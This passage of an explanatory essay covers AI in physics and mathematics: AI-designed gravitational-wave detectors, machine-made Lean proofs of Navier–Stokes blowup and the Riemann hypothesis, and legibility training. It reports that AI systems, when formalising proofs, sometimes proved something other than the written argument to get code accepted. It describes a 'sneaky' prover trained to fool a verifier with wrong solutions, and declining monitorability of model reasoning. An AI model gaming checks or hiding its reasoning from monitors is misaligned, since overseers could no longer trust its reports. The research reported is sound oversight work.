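| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars during and after a merger | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 for the neutron stars. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it might record nearly 69 times as many mergers. All these gains are simulated. The comparison includes quantum and laser noise, and Krenn and colleagues analyse heat noise separately.

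After the search, the researchers studied several of the best designs and found an unfamiliar arrangement in most of them. LIGO sends one laser through a beam splitter into both arms. The new designs shine two lasers into the arms from their outer sides, and the beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner of the L, which has two exits. If the lasers are exactly out of step, their ordinary light reaches the two exits with opposite signs, but the signal from a gravitational wave reaches both with the same sign. A mirror that closes one exit then makes the ordinary light cancel and the signal add up at the other. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs a single 152-watt laser.

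Two other designs leave both exits open and use the ordinary light there to drive further cavities, which amplify the signal and reduce quantum noise. A physicist who knows what happens at the corner can follow these designs as variations on one idea. Krenn and colleagues explain only some of the roughly 50 designs in this way. They published them all as a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo", hoping that other physicists will find new techniques in it.

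Each design is a list of lasers, mirrors and distances, and the simulator follows known optics, so the designs were never black boxes in the way a large neural network is. As with the packing rule c14, people could read the result before they knew why it was good, but the explanation is better here because it accounts for the signal with ordinary optics.

### Where no short formula competes

Some scientific problems seem to have no short formula. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) names two of the best-known successes of neural networks, neither of which produces an explicit formula. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein with an accuracy that, according to the paper, decades of human effort had not reached. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, belongs to a group of systems that often outperform traditional numerical methods.

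In the weather example, the black box beat a method that was itself only partly readable. The equations for the flow of air are short and physicists have long known them, but turning them into a forecast takes an enormous calculation that nobody could follow by hand. GraphCast replaces that calculation, which people could explain but not follow, with one that they can neither follow nor easily connect to the equations.

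AlphaFold is also partly understood. Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret, but note that its developers built in the biological fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. They also doubt that anyone could write the whole Standard Model of particle physics, or a network that imitates it, in simple functions. This evidence suggests that restricting models to short formulas would greatly reduce accuracy for proteins and weather, unlike for the dark-matter halos, though it doesn't prove that short formulas are impossible there.

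### The disagreement among physicists

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) contrast two views of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Guest, Kyle Cranmer (also a co-author of the dark-matter study) and Whiteson wrote in 2018, about neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider, that "generically we should anticipate a trade-off between performance and interpretability". Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off.

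The two positions disagree less than they seem to. An expectation about neural networks at a particle collider can have exceptions, and Rudin's claim is strongest when each input is meaningful on its own, which a detector's raw signals often are not. As a counterexample to the trade-off, Doboszewski and Elder cite Dold and Fahrion, who found in 2022 that machine learning could produce astronomical catalogues about as good as existing ones. But the existing catalogues came from conventional statistical fitting, so matching them is weak evidence that an interpretable model can match the best black box.

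Doboszewski and Elder say that a readable model can often be as accurate as a black box, but only after specialists have built a good deal of knowledge of the subject into it. The sacrifice is then their time rather than accuracy. The dark-matter formula is an example, since Cranmer and colleagues had to choose a network whose structure suited interacting bodies, find a penalty that worked and decide which parts to replace with formulas. Once in use, however, a readable model can save computing time. According to Gambhir and colleagues, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider often condense opaque networks into simpler, readable ones because these run faster on the collider's stream of data.

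Black-hole imaging data arrive faster than specialists can analyse them. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, published its first image of a black hole in 2019 from observations made in 2017. An image from the 2018 data followed in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers could use opaque machine learning to speed up the analysis and would have little need for readable models, as long as independent methods check the results.

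The telescope's array records only a small part of the incoming signal, so an algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions. To check the existing images, the astronomers ran several algorithms with many settings. They trust the ring because it appears under most of them, but not the bright spots on it, whose positions change from one method to another. They could add a neural network to this comparison without knowing how it works internally. The argument is convincing where independent methods exist, but it doesn't apply when a black box is the only method that can do the job.

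Doboszewski and Elder also found opacity in simulations that use no machine learning. To interpret the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers simulate the hot gas around it and compare the results with eleven observed properties. Six simulations seemed to match all eleven, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. People had written these simulations from known physics, yet they could not say with confidence which assumptions caused the failures. A network trained on the simulations would inherit their errors, and making the network readable would not remove them.

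### Whether understanding slows discovery

Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will develop new mathematics that they can share with each other but cannot explain to people. In that case, "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". This is a caveat, and they argue the opposite in the rest of their essay.

Their main reason is that a black box gives critics nothing to refute. If Kepler's law or Newton's fails, physicists can ask which assumption was wrong and look for a better one, whereas the developers of a network that predicts wrongly can only retrain it. Shalyt and colleagues add that large breakthroughs in physics have often come when data were scarce, a condition in which networks have the least to learn from. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, adds that when scientists can follow a theory, they can find its errors, form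 new hypotheses by analogy and connect it with other fields. If they lose this ability, he warns, they may need AI to explain theories as well as produce them.

Both sides argue mainly from history and from what might happen, and neither measures how much time understanding takes or saves. The answer probably depends on how quickly and cheaply people can test a result. Forecasters can compare a weather forecast with the actual weather within days, so they can learn from an opaque model's record how far to trust it. Holding the model back until somebody had explained it would mean years of worse forecasts.

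Nobody can build 50 gravitational-wave detectors to see which works best, and the simulation may have left something out. Physicists who know that a design depends on cancelling the laser light at one corner can work out how precisely the two lasers must stay out of phase, and test that on a bench before they rebuild an observatory. Analyzing the designs did not slow the search, because Krenn and colleagues began their analysis after the computer had found them.

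## Machine-made proofs that are verified before they are understood

Unlike physicists with a new detector design, mathematicians can use a computer to check a result they don't yet understand, as they did with the matrix multiplication schemes. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs for two of the best-known open problems in mathematics, one about fluids and one about prime numbers. Computers checked both proofs before anyone could fully explain why the proofs work.

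### What Lean checks

Most of these checks use Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and code meant to prove it. A small program called the kernel accepts the code only if every step follows from basic logical axioms. Kernels can have bugs, but *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) explains that programmers have written versions in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

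The check is strict but narrow. Suppose someone wants to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. If they type "at least 1" by mistake, Lean will accept a proof of that easier statement, and the original claim will still be unproved. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Mistakes of this kind do happen. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, people recently found faulty statements or non-standard assumptions in some of the Lean proofs that OpenAI has published.

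Lean also doesn't check any paper that comes with the code. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof of the claim about p and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. The code proves the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

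### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Real water cannot do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

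On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that blowup can happen. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working towards the same result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits, but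 OpenAI denies using their work.

The proof concerns a fluid pushed by an outside force. Clay's official problem has four versions, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Two require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever. The other two require a proof of breakdown and allow an outside force, such as stirring. OpenAI proved the breakdown versions and said it did not intend to claim the prize. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force.

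OpenAI's 166-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts with a flow and derives the force from it. Any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into them. The hard part is to choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, the core of the vortex changes as follows:

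| Quantity | Proportional to | Change when τ falls 10,000-fold, if h = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 100 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | 95 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | 105 times faster |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | 87 times smaller |

The core loses energy even as it speeds up, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. But the leftover force would become infinite where the core joins the slower fluid around it, so the construction adds many small ripples in a ring around the core. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes it grow. The ripples carry momentum in a way that cancels the infinite part of the force.

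### What the paper leaves out

The paper contains a four-page physical description and an 18-page outline of the proof, but mathematicians found it very hard to learn from. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

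These complaints date from the first two weeks after the announcement, so they are evidence that the paper explains the proof badly, but not that the proof is impossible to understand. The Lean code compiled, however, and Gómez-Serrano said the community therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about how AI companies were treating their subject. Gusev and Bernal Neira quote the medallists as calling the companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics". OpenAI later set up an independent group of mathematicians to help it review and explain new results. According to NPR, the group will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new results.

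### Where the paper and the Lean code differ

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code, which OpenAI had described as a formalisation of the results in the paper. They found places where Lean had checked something other than the paper's argument.

One of them is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a smooth function F with an average of zero, the task is to find a function φ, also with an average of zero, such that

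(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

The usual method splits F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant, solving the equation means dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. For the waves that make up F this divisor is never zero, but it can be small:

| Wave k | Length of k | Size of the divisor | 1 / divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2.2 | 0.172 | 5.8 |
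| (5, −2) | 5.4 | 0.071 | 14.1 |
| (12, −5) | 13.0 | 0.029 | 34.0 |

At worst, then, the division enlarges a wave in proportion to the length of k. The lemma is about how smooth F has to be to make up for this. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of these powers and the division uses up one more, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these terms over all pairs k is finite, so m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ, which is the bound in the paper.

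The Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives of F. Its bound is weaker than the paper's because it relies on an auxiliary result that sums terms of the form 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴, which uses one more power than the paper does.

This difference does not affect the final theorem, because the Lean proof needs only the weaker bound. The short calculation above suggests that the paper's stronger bound is also correct, but Lean has not checked it. Anyone who wants to use the paper's version of the lemma in other work has to check that bound by hand.

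In another place, the paper and the code bound the same quantity in different ways and get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the proof that Lean has checked is not the one in the paper that people are trying to understand.

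AI systems usually translate proofs into Lean in a way that makes such differences likely. The system writes some code and revises it until Lean accepts it, without testing whether the code still follows the written argument. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalise, the quickest way to get the code accepted is to prove something else.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their argument concerns resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, so it does not rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper. People could compare such a translation with the original line by line, but Bastounis and colleagues found even a few of these comparisons very time-consuming.

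### Proof digestion

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the work of understanding an existing proof "digestion". An earlier result by Alpöge and Buckmaster is an example of a partly digested proof. In August they used AI to prove that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth outside force. They checked the proof in Lean and then spent weeks reworking the text. Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone.

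Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the main idea earlier. It is to start with a broad, slow flow and add a small, fine ripple, which the flow amplifies until the ripple dominates. The next step adds a still finer ripple, which the first ripple amplifies, and so on, with the steps coming faster and faster until the blowup.

People also worked through an AI proof from Anthropic in August. A staff member without mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points all lie on one line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous record of about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the model wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Mathematicians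 then read and condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps. A separate proof later reached the same figures by a different method.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took longer to understand. By late September, other researchers had studied its construction in two papers, but in both they assumed the result was correct. When leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many criticised the companies for releasing papers that people could hardly follow, and for keeping other results secret.

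In their most recent example, OpenAI had announced three days earlier that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and has said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders cannot check an unpublished proof or begin to understand it.

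On 20 November there were three more announcements. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how well digested they were:

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force. They used AI heavily, but Tao calls their proof human-readable. It also has a Lean version.
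2. Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Tao calls it "technically human-readable" and the general strategy broadly clear, but thinks it needs more work to become a properly written proof.
3. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that existed only as Lean code.

The second proof uses a strategy that experts had expected. A computer first finds an approximate flow that keeps repeating its pattern at smaller scales and higher speeds. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists near the approximate one.

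### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians have had a good formula for their average frequency since the 1890s. The actual number of primes up to a given point is sometimes above and sometimes below the formula's estimate. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these deviations to the points where the zeta function equals zero. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these zeros lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. If he was right, the deviations are as small as they can be.

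Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note. He had guided the work by choosing a simpler situation in which he understood how to combine two ideas, but he wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". The extracts in thezvi, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, show part of the argument, which derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

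Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over, so the proof imitates it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

A specialist may learn something from this sketch, but it is far from a proof. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. News reports mentioned an explanation of more than 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later said was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also wrote that the Lean code compiled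 but was "full of garbage", and that he had published no written version because he could not have produced anything readable.

People also write very long proofs. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a rival draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Understanding AI describes it as a 900-page proof written without AI, which Masullo had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. The machine-written proof was much longer, but Lean had accepted it, whereas Masullo's might be wrong.

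### What outsiders had confirmed by early December

The day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified his proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
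2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

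These checks answer the main objections to trusting a proof that nobody has read. The statement is short enough for people to examine, Alpöge did not write it, and a single bug would not make all of the checkers accept an invalid proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also cover a broader version of the hypothesis, which the Lean communities' certificate does not mention.

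Hindustan Times wrote on 25 November that nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that either formal statement matched the original problem. This was wrong for the Riemann hypothesis, because the Lean communities had confirmed that statement four days earlier. A physics graduate student claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that the experts think the proof has held up.

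Outsiders could not check the result in the new Navier–Stokes paper in full, because a key step depends on a file of numerical data that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released with it. In late November the file was still unavailable, and no outside check had appeared.

| Claim | What outsiders had confirmed | How well people understood it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | The Lean code compiles; review of the paper was incomplete in late September | Physical picture and outline published; details hard to follow |
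| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | No full check, because data were missing | General strategy broadly clear |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Statement and proof, with several independent checkers | Nobody understood all of it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Nothing; the proof is unpublished | Not known |

The second and third rows show that verification and understanding can come in either order. Experts could follow the strategy of the Navier–Stokes paper before anyone outside could confirm it, but they could confirm the Riemann proof before they understood how it worked.

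The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its president remarked that the rules predate AI. The rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. A valid Lean file alone meets neither condition.

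### Whether machine proofs have to be hard to read

These proofs may be unreadable because machines reason in ways people cannot follow, or because the companies wanted correct proofs quickly and nobody made the systems produce clear ones.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives some support to both. He expects AI to produce proofs so long and tangled that nobody could understand them in a lifetime, though he thinks people can presumably still read OpenAI's 166 pages. He attributes the unreadable proofs to training, where the reward that matters most is the proof checker's verdict, which is the same for a clear proof and an obscure one. That is a good reason to expect unreadable proofs from present methods, but it does not show that readable ones are impossible.

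Nearly all of the Riemann proof's 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems.

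The shortened Lean proof still has 76,000 lines, far too many to take in. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models. Its 265-page second version, dated 22 November, shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so a reader can see the top level of the argument but has to rely on the Lean code for the rest.

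The proof may also be hard for reasons unrelated to machines. Tao wrote that, on a very early look, it appeared to use the full power of modern work in two of the most technical areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Few people know both well. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, but no one has done so yet.

Smaller examples suggest that machine proofs are sometimes easy to understand. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a correct proof to translate, which showed that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when A is a real symmetric matrix. The original proof first changed to coordinates in which A has a simpler form. The model left out this step and used the fact that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Its proof was an unfaithful translation, but it is simpler than the original.

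The proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force is better evidence, because it is a major result. Its authors used AI heavily, and one of them also produced the Riemann proof. The two proofs differ in subject as well as presentation, so the comparison is imperfect. But the Euler proof does show that people can read a proof made with heavy use of AI, at least when mathematicians are willing to write it up.

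On this evidence, much of the obscurity so far comes from a lack of effort to make the proofs clear. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is too early to know how much obscurity will remain after people have tidied the argument. A direct test would have one system write two proofs of the same theorem, one scored only by Lean and the other also by how well mathematicians can explain it afterwards. None of these teams ran this test, although researchers have trained models to write checkable solutions to much easier problems.

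Two correct proofs of the same theorem are equally accurate, even if only one is readable. But requiring a readable proof takes more time, and the search may never find one. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for their proof and 17 more for the Lean code, while Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks making their earlier Euler proof presentable.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on what people want from the proof. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof confirms that assumption even if nobody understands the proof. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis. Maynard, who was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, told The New York Times that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

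Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who also puts understanding first, defended Alpöge, arguing that mathematicians could now begin to work on the proof. What happened in the days after the release supports Calegari, since Rubinstein had a 164-page first draft of his guide by 21 November. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI's committee can start on the Yang–Mills proof, because it is unpublished.

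## Language models trained to be easier to read

For language models, researchers have run a simpler form of the direct test that is missing for the big proofs. They changed how strongly training pushed a model to be readable, kept much of the rest of the training the same, and measured the loss in accuracy. This makes it easier to tell how much of an accuracy gap comes from readability. They have done this for the solutions a model writes and for the calculations inside it.

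### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to solve school word problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

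In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers showed paid checkers solutions from different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was right. The checkers made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

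To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had a strong model, the prover, write for a much weaker one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth of the computing. The verifier stood in for a human reader. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover gets each problem with an instruction to be "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, training rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it rewards wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
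3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The sneaky role stops the verifier from accepting a solution just because it looks tidy. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, so the father came out at 75 even though all the arithmetic was correct.

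The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for that problem. With invented scores, it works like this:

| Verifier's score, compared with the average | Answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 above | Correct | +2 | −2 |
| 1 above | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Below | Either | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −1, the same as the wrong answer in the second row. This reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put being correct first, but with it the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

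### How much accuracy the readable solutions gave up

By the end of training, the prover was much better at mathematics, and people could check its helpful solutions as accurately as those of the starting model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the gain of training only for correct answers, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

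The experiment is good evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to check. The 20-point figure is a less reliable measure of how much accuracy a model must lose to be readable. Part of the loss may come from the reward, which penalised correct but unconvincing solutions. Part may also come from using one network as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning the sneaky role.

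Kirchner and colleagues suggest a third reason, which is that their prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the trade-off. They also used only one set of fairly easy problems, and a checker with more than 45 seconds might have coped better with the long solutions.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor solutions. A developer therefore has to find a verifier between these extremes, one that can check a solution only when it is clearly explained.

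### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee tested separating problem-solving from presentation. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution, keeping the answer the same, so that a small verifier could check it.

The translator is trained in a version of the same game. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. Training rewards a convincing translation when that answer is right, but a more convincing translation of a wrong answer gets a lower reward, so the translator has no incentive to hide the solver's mistakes. In its sneaky role, the translator argues for a wrong answer.

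| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. It is less clear how much readability improved, because Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and more structured but did not ask people to check them. The table may also overstate the advantage over the ordinary game, which kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain in their experiment, compared with half in the 2024 experiment. Kim and Lee used much weaker models, and they point out that their prover had no room for rough work before writing its solution.

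A translation explains the answer after the fact, so it may not describe how the solver found it. This matters little for a mathematics problem, because a reader can check the argument on the page. It would matter to a reader who wanted to know whether the solver had used a method that fails on other problems.

### How readable current models' reasoning is

Many newer models write out hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 examples of this reasoning from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They gave much weaker models openings of different lengths from successful attempts, recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem, and averaged the results across lengths.

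More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, while Magistral-Small ranked seventh for accuracy and last for usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

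The study compares finished models that differ in size, data and training, so it cannot show that accuracy made the reasoning less useful. It also tested whether the reasoning helped weak models, not whether it helped people. One finding counts against the assumption that shorter reasoning is clearer, since Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 686 tokens and ranked seventh for usefulness, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second.

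Developers also read this reasoning to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and called preserving it a core goal of the company's research. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, a more efficient design that runs data through the same layers repeatedly. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

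### Forcing most weights to zero

A clear written solution doesn't make the calculations inside the model easier to understand. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent both during training.

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

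To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it:

1. A program switches off some of the network's nodes, which are neurons and the points where layers read and write information. It fixes each of these at its average value, so that the node no longer responds to the input.
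2. It adjusts the choice of nodes to keep as few as possible while the error on the task stays below a set limit. The usual limit corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
3. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit. Its size is the number of those weights, which Gao and colleagues call edges.

The average circuit size is a geometric mean, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

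The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the sparse model did badly on that task, which is evidence that it uses these circuits.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

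First, an early layer calculates two numbers for each token. One, a quote detector, is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other, which indicates the type, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Then an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, looks for the token with a high quote detector and copies its type to the end of the text. Suppose, with invented values, that the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and that the head multiplies it by 5. The head gives each token a share in proportion to e raised to the result, so the opening mark gets

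e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4 = 0.94.

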